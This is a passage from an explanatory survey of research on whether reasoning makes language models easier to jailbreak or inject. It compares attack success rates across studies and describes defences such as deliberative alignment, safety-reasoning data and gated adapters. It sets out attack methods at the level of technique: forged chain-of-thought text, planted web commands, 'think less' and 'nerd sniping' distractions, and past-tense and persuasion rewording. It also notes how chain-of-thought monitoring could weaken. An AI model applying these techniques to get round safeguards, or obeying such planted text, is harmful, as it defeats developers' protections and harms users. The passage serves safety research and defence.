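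The probes also predicted, before the model had written anything, which attacks would succeed. The researchers grouped 626 jailbreak attempts by the CoTness of the injected text. In the lowest group 9% succeeded, and in the highest 90%. They also grouped 1,000 attempts to plant a command in a web page by Userness. The command was always the same, and only the claim about who had written it varied. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

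### Whether role confusion is the cause

The jailbreak result is less impressive than it looks. Half of the 626 attempts used forgeries in the model's style and half used the rephrased versions, so a probe that only distinguished the two would still predict success quite well.

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. But CoTness lost most of its power to predict success when he compared only forgeries written in the same style. About 95% of the difference between the activations for the two styles lay outside the directions that the probe used. Both findings suggest that CoTness might correlate with success without causing it.

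Mogford tried to settle this by changing the activations directly, using 16 harmful questions. Pushing the model towards or away from CoTness changed the probe's reading but not the success rate. A push designed specifically to change compliance hardly worked either, so the method was too weak to show anything for or against role confusion. When he replaced the activations for forged text with those for its rephrased version, the success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. He concluded that the question remained open.

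One of the paper's authors replied that the probe measures role perception and was never meant to capture the cause itself. The author's case rests mainly on the planted commands. The command's text was always the same, so it is hard to think of anything other than role perception that would raise both Userness and compliance. The author conceded that the forged reasoning experiment is harder to interpret, because rephrasing changes many things at once.

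The evidence for role confusion is therefore stronger for commands that pose as the user's than for text that poses as the model's reasoning. In later steering experiments on gpt-oss-20b, pushing a planted command's activations towards those of user text greatly increased how often the model obeyed it, but those experiments didn't test forged reasoning. Style can give a forgery undeserved influence whether or not role confusion is the explanation.

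### What newer models do

OpenAI has since replaced o4-mini and the GPT-5 models that Ye and colleagues attacked. In their write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning, but they give no new success rates. They also cite a May 2026 paper in which Claude Opus 4.5 still failed 11% of the time against automated prompt injections and GPT-5.4 failed 25% of the time, though that paper didn't repeat their attack.

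Ye and colleagues think the newer models resist because they have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, rather than because they read the tags correctly. They can't check this with probes because they don't have access to the models' activations. If they are right, an attacker who imitates the newer models' style more closely might succeed again.

This kind of resistance could also make a model's chain of thought less useful to developers who read it to catch misbehaviour. A model that can't use the tags to tell forged reasoning from its own has to give both somewhat less weight, so it may sometimes disregard conclusions it reached itself. Its chain of thought would then be a less reliable guide to what it is about to do.

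## Whether reasoning makes models easier or harder to talk round

Somebody who says that reasoning models are easier to manipulate could mean any of these things:

- Training a model to reason erodes its refusals.
- Switching reasoning on makes attacks on the same model succeed more often.
- Attacks succeed more often still when the model reasons for longer.
- Reasoning makes a model yield more readily to arguments in particular.

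Each could be true while the others are false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that attacks succeed against an ordinary model 40% of the time. A developer trains it to reason, and attacks now succeed 60% of the time with the reasoning switched off and 45% with it on. The training raised the success rate by 20 points, and the reasoning lowered it by 15. A researcher who compared only the ordinary model with the finished reasoning model would find a rise of 5 points and could easily miss both effects. Many published comparisons look only at these two conditions.

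### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

The best evidence that reasoning training erodes refusals comes from Yong and Bach. The open models they tested gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of plain requests before the training and at least 60% after it. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in a larger model, R1-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distilling its main reasoning model, R1, into Meta's Llama 3.3. They also compared R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, and tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

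These are the shares of unsafe responses, or of successful attacks, in percent:

| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 48.4 | 29.9 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 19.1 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 29.6 | 56.8 | 17.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
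| Jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
| Direct prompt injection | 15.8 | 33.7 | 26.5 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 58.2 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 43.6 |

R1-70B, which was made by training Llama further, did worse than Llama on all four tests of openly harmful requests. This is fairly good evidence that the extra training weakened refusals. The results for R1 and V3 were more mixed. R1 was safer than V3 on the broadest test but much less safe on the two about computer security.

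But both DeepSeek reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than their counterparts, by 8 and 11 points. Zhou and colleagues found that the model sometimes identified the danger in its chain of thought and then gave a fairly safe answer. This could explain the difference between the tests. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, and a model that first works out what is being asked is more likely to recognize the harm. That step wouldn't help when the request is openly harmful, so the damage from training would show up in full.

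Reasoning models were, however, more vulnerable to direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks succeeded about twice as often against R1-70B as against Llama, though the gap between R1 and V3 was smaller. Indirect injection succeeded almost equally often against reasoning and ordinary models.

o3-mini had the lowest rate in every row, and it is a reasoning model too. If reasoning training damages refusals, OpenAI evidently more than made up for it. Zhou and colleagues caution that they couldn't see how OpenAI protects the model, so external safeguards may have helped. Over-refusal explains little of its lead, since o3-mini refused only 7.2% of a set of harmless requests, while the other models fully or partly refused 2.0% to 5.2%. A study that compared o3-mini with Llama would conclude that reasoning makes models safer, and one that compared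 R1-70B with Llama could conclude the opposite, mainly because the two developers had done different amounts of safety training.

The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of models. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran 35 sets of attack prompts against three reasoning models and three roughly matched ordinary ones. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. The small gap conceals large ones in both directions:

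| Kind of attack | Sets of prompts | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from an automated search | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Text added to the end of a request | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play as a model without rules | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Codes that take control of a terminal | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
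| Code that attacks a reader's web browser | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

Almost half of the sets are role-play prompts, so these dominate the overall average. If each of the seven kinds counted equally, the reasoning models would come out slightly worse, with a rate of 45.1% compared with 44.4% for the others. Neither weighting is more correct, because nobody knows how often real attackers use each kind.

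The largest gap in favour of the ordinary models comes from a single set of prompts, the automated jailbreaks, and it reverses for Llama. These jailbreaks succeeded 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% against R1, but 48.1% against Llama and 25.9% against its reasoning counterpart. All four percentages are multiples of 1/27, so each seems to rest on just 27 responses.

The paired models also differ in ways other than reasoning. One pair is a general reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family and a Qwen model for writing code. Another is Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter reasoning version of it. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the Llama reasoning model had some defence that the other two reasoning models lacked. If so, part of the apparent effect of reasoning comes from who trained the model.

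*Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, May 2025) compared three reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts under four jailbreak attacks. The reasoning model complied less often in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were only 2 or 3 percentage points. In the exception, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ complied 68.2% of the time and its counterpart 7.8%. That gap was large enough that QwQ also complied more often on average across the four attacks, at 84% compared with 71%.

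### Fewer harmful answers, but worse ones

A model that complies less often can still do more harm if its harmful answers are more useful to an attacker. Lu and colleagues express this as a product. In simplified form, the expected harm is

*H* = *V* × *D*

where *V* is the share of what the model is willing to write that people would consider dangerous, and *D* is how harmful that dangerous part is on average, which rises with its level of detail. If reasoning lowers *V* from 0.4 to 0.3 but raises *D* from 1 to 1.5, then *H* rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

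They also offer a proof that reasoning lowers *V*, but it assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that each further step of reasoning can only move content from what the model considers safe to what it considers dangerous, whereas self-jailbreaking moves content in the opposite direction. It also assumes that a disproportionate share of the content removed from the safe category at the first step is dangerous.

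Lu and colleagues tested whether *D* rises by having judges compare a reasoning model's answer with its counterpart's and choose the one that was more harmful and specific. With draws counted as half, human judges chose OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o 63% of the time, and QwQ over its counterpart 51% of the time. Three language models also judged three pairs of models each. The reasoning model's share ranged from 44% to 63% and was above half in eight of these nine comparisons, though often only just. The effect is clear for o1 and weak for the others. Lu and colleagues present two more results as support, but their definitions and their text are inconsistent about which direction means more harm.

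Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern. They took policy questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, and scored how helpful each answer was. The reasoning models scored higher overall, with answers that were usually longer and better organised. The reasoning models were also more skilful at phishing. A grading model gave R1 an average of 2.89 for its social skills in the phishing conversations, on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.17 for V3.

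Most attack success rates count a vague harmful answer and a detailed one equally, so a comparison based on them may make the more capable model look safer than it is. The extra harm from more detailed answers comes from capability in general, though. A stronger model without a chain of thought would presumably write better phishing messages too.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought. Comparing these two modes tests the effect of reasoning much more directly than comparing two models, because the weights and safety training stay the same.

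*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) compared three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. The researchers sent 2,000 harmful requests from a public collection of jailbreaks and had an automatic classifier judge the answers. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. With 2,000 requests, the two larger increases are unlikely to be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence that switching reasoning on makes a model less safe, but it covers only one family of open models.

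A much larger survey suggests instead that reasoning makes models harder to talk round. In May 2026, the security vendor Adversa AI published *100 AI Models against IICL attack*, which reports an attack success rate of 9.2% with reasoning and 39.4% without. The attack comes from *Involuntary In-Context Learning* and relies on the model to continue a pattern of examples. Adversa tested 50 entries with reasoning and 50 without, counting each model in each mode as a separate entry, and collected almost 25,000 responses.

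The average hides big differences between companies:

| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 96.6% | 1.3% |
| Moonshot | 70.8% | 9.2% |
| Anthropic | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tencent | 21.6% | 73.1% |

xAI and Tencent have the largest gaps in the survey, in opposite directions, and neither gap comes from one model in two modes. Both come from pairs of different models, so Adversa acknowledges that they may partly reflect newer safety training or a different training history. Some of the other pairs are true switches on the same weights, and some compare a cheaper and a more expensive model of the same generation. The pooled 9.2% and 39.4% mix all of these together.

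Adversa used only five harmful requests and repeated them many times. Its margins of error are under one percentage point, but they are calculated as if every response were independent. The real uncertainty is much larger, because a model that fails once on a request will often fail on it again. Most of the models also ran through an intermediary service that may have filtered some traffic. Even so, 22 entries with reasoning never failed while their counterparts without reasoning did, which would be hard to explain if reasoning generally made this attack easier.

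Anthropic published the most useful comparison for indirect prompt injection in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The card gives results for three models in both modes, without external safeguards. The first rate in each cell is for a single attempt. The rate in brackets is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, or one of ten for browsing:

| Setting | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
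|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | 0.7% (17.5%) | 0.3% (10.0%) |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% (87.5%) | 18.3% (70.0%) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 20.0% (85.7%) | 17.8% (78.6%) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | 35.4% (85.7%) | 28.0% (78.6%) |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% (92.9%) | 41.8% (92.9%) |
| Browsing | Opus 4.6 | 0.49% (2.83%) | 0.29% (2.06%) |
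| Browsing | Opus 4.5 | 5.06% (16.20%) | 6.40% (18.77%) |
| Browsing | Sonnet 4.5 | 16.23% (49.36%) | 20.45% (54.24%) |

Reasoning lowered the single-attempt rate in five of the nine rows and raised it in three. For Sonnet 4.5, it nearly halved the rate in coding but more than doubled it in computer use, so reasoning can make the same model safer or less safe, depending on the task.

Anthropic also reports a test on Gray Swan's older benchmark, in which an agent uses various tools. When allowed a hundred attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 14.8% of cases with reasoning off and 21.7% with it on. Gray Swan had corrected its grading, so these figures can't be compared with the 63% reported earlier for Opus 4.5. Anthropic couldn't explain why the rate was higher with reasoning on, because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses. It said reasoning had made its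 previous models more robust. That fits its coding results but not its browsing results for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so 14.8% and 21.7% correspond to roughly three and four of them, and a difference of about one scenario is weak evidence. The browsing test has 389 scenarios, but the increase for Opus 4.5 is only 10 scenarios, from 63 to 73, which could also be chance.

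How much reasoning appears to protect a model also depends on the strength of the attacker. Anthropic first ran the computer-use test with a weaker attacker, which never succeeded against Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, it succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 7.1% against Opus 4.6. When Anthropic switched to the stronger attacker in the table, reasoning prevented a successful attack on each model in only one of the 14 scenarios.

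### Reasoning for longer

Zaremba and colleagues ran the main study of whether more reasoning helps models resist attacks. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini different amounts of time to reason, without training them against the attacks or telling them what to expect.

Many of the researchers' tests used arithmetic. They gave the model a sum to solve and told it to ignore the text in a marked section, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42 whatever the sum was, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more text, but for any fixed amount of text, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

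The exception was at the lowest levels of reasoning, where a little more reasoning at first made the attack work better if the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7. The researchers think the model had previously reasoned too little to carry out the attacker's instruction, which would be a small example of capability helping an attacker before it helps the defender.

The planted web-page instructions to output "COMPROMISED" gave much the same result, with the attack success rate falling to zero in most settings. The researchers also tested 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests. They looked only at the worst tenth of the model's answers to each request, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks worked best, and even these answers became safer almost steadily with more reasoning.

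More reasoning did not help the target model resist an attacker that could rewrite the request. The attacker was another model, which got up to 25 tries at each request and was given a description of how the target had responded to earlier tries. It usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the target reasoned. According to Zaremba and colleagues, the attacker often removed the sign of bad intent, so the target's answer may have been within OpenAI's policy even though the grader counted it as harmful. They compare extra reasoning to giving a judge more time, which helps the judge apply a clear law but doesn't close a loophole in it.

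That is a reasonable defence of the model, but the attacker still gets information that may be usable, as it was in *Intent Laundering*. Longer reasoning would help against such attacks only if the model used it to consider what somebody could do with the answer.

OpenAI also hired people to attack o1-preview. Forty red-teamers tried to get sexual, illegal, extremist or self-harm content at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels:

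| Effort level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

This part of the study is the most relevant to semantic attacks because people were trying to talk a model into harm. The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. But with 20 successes per level, the margins of error are wide, roughly ±5 attempts at the lowest level and ±10 at the highest if attempts are independent. The highest and lowest levels probably differ, but the levels between them are indistinguishable.

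The results for prompts from other levels may exaggerate the effect a little, because the prompts used at level 1 were probably stronger than those used at level 5. The prompts used at level 1 had already worked on the model when it reasoned more, while those used at level 5 had worked when it reasoned less.

Attackers can also try to reduce how much a model reasons. The "think less" attack described by Zaremba and colleagues combines a prompt to cut reasoning short with 64 examples of the bad behaviour the attacker wants. Under this attack, o1-mini reasoned much less and failed more often, while o1-preview was harder to affect. Developers can at least watch for suspiciously short chains of thought.

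The opposite attack, "nerd sniping", gets the model to waste its effort. Zaremba and colleagues noticed that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every effort level except the lowest. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. An automated attacker sometimes found this weakness by itself and distracted the model with other work. The puzzles in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* distract models in much the same way, though that paper's own tests of length gave mixed results.

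So a higher effort setting made the model safer on average, but at a given setting, unusually long reasoning was associated with more failures. A confusing attack may cause both the long reasoning and the failure. A study that sorts answers by reasoning length can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that varies the effort setting.

### Arguments in particular

The evidence so far doesn't show that reasoning models are any easier to persuade, because most of the attacks contain no argument. Adversa added a research role for the model to its attack and found that this helped very little. It concluded that the attack works through the structure of the pattern and relies little on social engineering.

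In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion directly by having language models argue with each other. After one model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, another argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers recorded whether the first model changed its answer. Three of the models, from Google, Alibaba and Tencent, could run with reasoning on or off.

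Switching reasoning on made these models harder to persuade. The share that adopted the wrong answer fell by 3.4 percentage points on average when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when a reasoning persuader also sent its chain of thought. Telling ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but less. The researchers always put the correct answer at A and the wrong one at D, which could have biased the results, but the pattern across models held when they swapped the two.

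The same study suggests that models respond to features of an argument that are unrelated to its quality. In one comparison, the persuader's argument worked 46.3% of the time alone and 65.8% of the time with the persuader's chain of thought added. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with other text of the same length, random tokens worked 61.6% of the time and repeating the conclusion worked 70.9% of the time. With another model's reasoning about the same question, which may have contradicted the argument, the rate dropped to 32.4%.

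If length alone persuades a model, "argue into harm" may misdescribe what long persuasive prompts do. Ye and colleagues similarly found that, in forged reasoning, an absurd reason worked almost as well as a plausible one.

It isn't clear that resistance to wrong answers carries over to harmful requests. Because a multiple-choice question has a correct answer, a reasoning model can work it out again and notice that the argument is wrong. But a pretext or a moral dilemma can be logical and still rest on a false claim about the world, which the model can't check by reasoning alone. Reasoning should help most when the argument contains a mistake that the model can detect from the text.

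The tests by Chua and colleagues and by Meincke and colleagues used harmful requests. They don't show that reasoning models are easier to persuade, but neither study isolates the effect of reasoning. In the comparison by Krishna and colleagues, role-play was the closest thing to persuasion, and the reasoning models did 4 points worse on it.

In *Confirming Our Biases?* (August 2026), Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether higher reasoning effort makes a model harder to steer. They wrote 160 prompts on ten subjects, from abortion to gravity. In half of them, the user stated a belief, asked the model to focus on evidence for or against it, and then asked a yes-or-no question. The prompts came in opposite pairs, so even if a model ignored the steering, half of its answers would match it.

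At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Pro followed the steering 84% of the time, GPT-5 Nano 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 59%. The rates were nearly the same at medium effort. The three models without a reasoning setting ranged from 68% to 75%, between Claude and the other two, so the ability to reason didn't predict which models were easy to steer.

Adas and colleagues didn't test any model with reasoning off, so they could have missed an effect of reasoning that is already complete at medium effort. In their prompts, the user also says openly which side they want. A model that takes that side may be following an instruction it has no reason to refuse, and the researchers didn't ask for anything harmful. When the user only stated a belief, without asking for support or criticism, most models stayed close to the 50% expected by chance.

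### How to test each claim separately

To find out whether reasoning training erodes refusals, a developer could train two copies of a safety-trained model, one on mathematics problems with worked reasoning and the other on the same problems with only the final answers. The second copy is necessary because further training on harmless data can weaken refusals even without any reasoning in it. Both copies would then respond to harmful requests without a chain of thought, so that any difference came from the training and not from reasoning during the test. The developer could repeat the experiment with safety examples mixed into both sets of data. If the difference disappeared, the damage would have come from leaving out safety examples, which developers can fix, as o3-mini's results suggest.

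Testing the effect of switching reasoning on requires a single model trained to work both with and without it. The Qwen3 experiment comes close to this. It would be better with an adaptive attacker that practised on each mode separately, since attacks developed against a model without reasoning may be the wrong ones for a model with it. The judge should see only the final answer, because Zhou and colleagues found that R1's chains of thought were unsafe more often than its answers, and a judge who read both would make reasoning look worse.

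To test how the length of reasoning affects refusals, researchers could stop the chain of thought after a randomly chosen number of tokens and make the model answer. Changing the effort setting isn't enough, because the model still decides how much to write at each setting. Choosing the length at random keeps difficult attacks from tending to get the longest chains. Researchers would also need to vary what the model reasons about, because a thousand tokens about whether the pupil is lying might strengthen a refusal, while a thousand tokens about a sudoku might weaken it.

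Whether reasoning makes models more open to argument is a question about a difference between two differences. Let *A* be the success rate when a request comes with an argument, and *C* the rate when it comes with harmless text of the same length. The quantity of interest is

(*A* − *C*) with reasoning on, minus (*A* − *C*) with reasoning off

A positive result would mean that arguments raise the success rate more when the model reasons. Meincke and colleagues measured *A* and *C* for reasoning models only with reasoning on, which gives only the first half of this expression. Anyone running the full comparison would also have to decide beforehand whether to measure the gain in percentage points or in proportion to the starting rate. If an argument raises success from 20% to 30% with reasoning on and from 40% to 55% with it off, the gain in percentage points is larger with reasoning off, but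 the proportional gain is larger with reasoning on.

Any of these experiments would need more requests than most of the published ones used. As a rule of thumb, the number of requests for each condition is

*n* ≈ 16 · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the typical success rate and *d* is the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect reliably. With *p* at 40%, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,500 requests per condition. With 100 requests, a common size in this field, only differences of around 20 points would reliably show up. Using the same requests in both conditions reduces the number somewhat, but measuring a difference between two differences increases it, usually by a factor of about two for each of the four conditions.

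## Training the reasoning itself

Refusal training shows a model the refusal but not the reasoning that should lead to it. With a reasoning model, a developer can also train the chain of thought. OpenAI did this for its o-series reasoning models, which began with o1, and called the method deliberative alignment.

### Deliberative alignment

In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company gives two reasons why earlier safety training failed. Models had to answer immediately, with no time to think about difficult cases, and they had to guess the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples. The new method teaches the model the text of the rules in four steps:

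1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave the model requests along with the safety policy for each kind of request, and the model wrote chains of thought that referred to the policy. A grading model that could also see the policy filtered the results.
3. OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers. The model now had to produce the same reasoning without the policy in front of it, so it had to learn what the policy said.
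4. The model then practised through reinforcement learning, with rewards from the same grader.

Nobody had to write or label the example answers, which makes the method cheap to extend when a policy changes.

In OpenAI's main example, a user wrote a request in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the request in its chain of thought and found that the user wanted to take payments the police couldn't trace. It identified the attempted trick, went through the policy, and refused. A model that decodes a request first can apply what it learned from requests in plain English, so reasoning should help a lot with the kind of mismatched generalisation that let Base64 requests past GPT-4. It should help less with a false pretext, because that is already in plain English.

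OpenAI reports that o1 refused more jailbreaks and fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect. Zaremba and colleagues found that o1 was still vulnerable to reworded harmful requests, and Yuan and colleagues found the same for o3.

### Teaching smaller models to reason about safety

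OpenAI didn't release its policies or training data, so other researchers built their own. *STAR-1* (2025) drew on AI companies' public usage policies to write a policy for each of eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then used the relevant policy to reason about harmful requests, which produced a public set of about 1,000 examples. In *STAR-S* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues have the model write its own examples under a set of safety rules, train it on them, and repeat the process. Each round is meant to improve the model's reasoning, which should produce better examples for the next round.

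Training a model to copy another model's safety reasoning doesn't always work well. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small student models on safety reasoning written by seven teacher models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Bigger teachers were usually safer but didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also damaged their students' general abilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half of its performance on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

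The students' refusals were also inconsistent. For many of the requests that a student had answered harmfully, most of eight new answers to the same request were safe. To find out where the harmful answers came from, the researchers compared the trained student with the same model before the training. They fed both the same text and computed the cosine similarity

*h* · *b* / (‖*h*‖ ‖*b*‖)

where *h* is the trained model's activation at the last token and *b* is the original model's. Harmful answers tended to have a higher similarity than safe ones, from which Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the original model.

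That may be right, but a simpler explanation might be that low similarity is just a sign that the text contains a refusal, since the training changed the model's refusals more than anything else. The measure is useful either way. When the researchers generated eight answers and kept the one with the lowest similarity, attacks succeeded 28% to 35% less often on three benchmarks. However, the students' performance fell by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, and a provider would have to generate eight times as much text.

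### What fifty examples repaired

After training on 1,000 science and mathematics problems, s1.1-7B had learned to argue itself into compliance. To fix this, Yong and Bach added 50 randomly chosen safety examples from STAR-1 to those problems and trained the original Qwen model again on the combined set. The new model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in two benchmarks and did as well as s1.1-7B on science and mathematics.

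It is surprising that so few examples were enough, but they only had to restore roughly the level of safety the model had before its reasoning training. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of these requests, and the repaired model did so for 4.9%. The result is good evidence that developers of open reasoning models could avoid the damage with little extra training data, but it doesn't show that 50 examples could make a model safe if it was never safe to begin with.

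Most of the requests in the headline result were plainly harmful, with no attempt at disguise. Yong and Bach also tried several known jailbreaks, none of which had appeared in the safety examples, and repeated the experiment with a Llama model:

| Test | Qwen-based, before | Qwen-based, after | Llama-based, before | Llama-based, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
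| Published template attack | 85.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 16.7% |
| Past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Forced opening words | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak collection | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The repair also worked against attacks the model hadn't seen, though less well than against plain requests. Requests in the past tense succeeded more than three times as often as plain requests against the repaired Qwen-based model. All of these attacks already existed, and the researchers don't report adapting any of them to the repaired models, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

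Training the Llama model on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples instead of 50 lowered its WildJailbreak rate only from 24.6% to 21.4%. RECAP, a method that trains models on flawed reasoning, lowered it to 11.3%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning data should include attacks as well as plain harmful requests.

The repaired model still made excuses in many of its safe answers. Yong and Bach found that its activations had moved away from compliance, which could explain why the excuses no longer led to harm. But a model less inclined to comply may also refuse more harmless requests, and tests of science and mathematics can't detect that.

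### Reasoning from guidelines

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, compares safety reasoning with refusal training on the same illegal requests. The researchers gave GPT-4o each request along with written guidelines on how to think about it, such as breaking the problem into steps and checking its own reasoning. Two other models then discarded any response that didn't follow the guidelines or didn't refuse. Finally, the researchers removed the guidelines and trained Llama models to maximise

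*p*(*T*, *y* | *x*)

which is the probability of the reasoning *T* and the refusal *y* given only the request *x*. Refusal training maximises only the probability of *y*.

Here are the attack success rates for the larger training set:

| Attack | 8B, refusals only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
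| Jailbreaks shared online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive arguments | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

The training data contained none of these attacks except the plain requests, so the model learned something more general than a list of bad requests. The proportional improvement was smallest for persuasion and automated rewriting, the attacks most like those of a person who argues with a model and rewords the request after each refusal. The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, helped select the training examples and scored the final answers, which might make the results look slightly better than they are.

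Adding guidelines on the user's intent, the model's role and cultural context further lowered the success rate of persuasion attacks on the 8B model, from 44% to 30%. The choice of teacher model mattered at least as much. When a distilled DeepSeek model supplied the reasoning instead of GPT-4o, persuasion succeeded 80% of the time without the added guidelines and 42% with them.

An experiment with simpler versions of the method shows that a model can recognise harm and still produce it. In one version, the model gave each step of its reasoning a safety score from 0 to 1, but sometimes scored a step 0.0 and then wrote out the harmful answer. The researchers therefore added a last step in which the model finds its lowest score and has to base its answer on it. With the small training set, jailbreaks shared online succeeded 30% of the time without scores, 11% with scores, and 4.5% when the last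 step was added.

But two methods that involve no reasoning worked better against persuasion in these tests. On Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained for safety, the reasoning-based method lowered the success rate of persuasive arguments from 32% to 26%, while the other two, which act on the model's activations, lowered it to 4% and 2%. One of the two, usually known as Circuit Breakers, trains the model so that its activations become incoherent when it starts to produce something harmful, so whatever argument led it to that point no longer matters. According to *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, adding reasoning to Circuit Breakers made it even more robust.

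### Explaining an argument without acting on it

Chua and colleagues based their defence against moral dilemmas, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), on the difference between discussing an act and helping with it. If the pupil brings up the classmate who may lose her scholarship, a homework assistant with ERR should discuss whether leaking the answers would be justified, but not reveal them. It should simply help with harmless requests.

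To make training examples, Chua and colleagues took scenarios from their own attack, TRIAL, and had Llama 3.1 8B write reasoning and a purely analytical response for each. They added 1,500 ordinary instructions with helpful responses. They then attached two parts to the model. The first is a gate, a small classifier that reads the activations at layer 12 and estimates how likely the request is to be malicious. The second is a set of adapters, small additional weights in layers 16 to 31, which push the model towards the analytical response. For each adapted layer, the output becomes

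*y* = *Wx* + (*g*(*x*) + ε) · *a*(*x*)

where *Wx* is what the layer would normally compute, *a*(*x*) is the adapter's correction, *g*(*x*) is the gate's estimate between 0 and 1, and ε is an optional minimum strength. Suppose that *Wx* is 10, *a*(*x*) is −4 and ε is 0. If the gate gives 0.9, the output is 6.4. If it gives 0, the output stays at 10 and the model behaves as if it had no defence at all.

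The researchers trained the gate first, with a penalty for opening on harmless requests, and then froze it while they trained the adapters. If they had trained both together, the gate could have learned to stay shut, because unused adapters can't cause errors.

ERR cut TRIAL's success rate from 66% to 1% for Llama and from 44% to 1% for Mistral. The test requests were new, but ERR's training used scenarios from the same attack. Results from two other attacks on Llama are better evidence that ERR generalises. The success rate fell from 20% to zero for a persuasion method and from 23% to zero for a method that disguises the request.

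The gate looks like the weak point. On four kinds of attack that weren't in its training, a gate at layer 12 gave an average probability of harm of only 0.33, compared with 0.77 for a gate at layer 24. Chua and colleagues chose the earlier layer so that the adapters could act before the model was committed to helping. A partly open gate was evidently enough in their tests, but an attacker who found wording that kept the gate closed would face an almost undefended model.

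### What the defences cost

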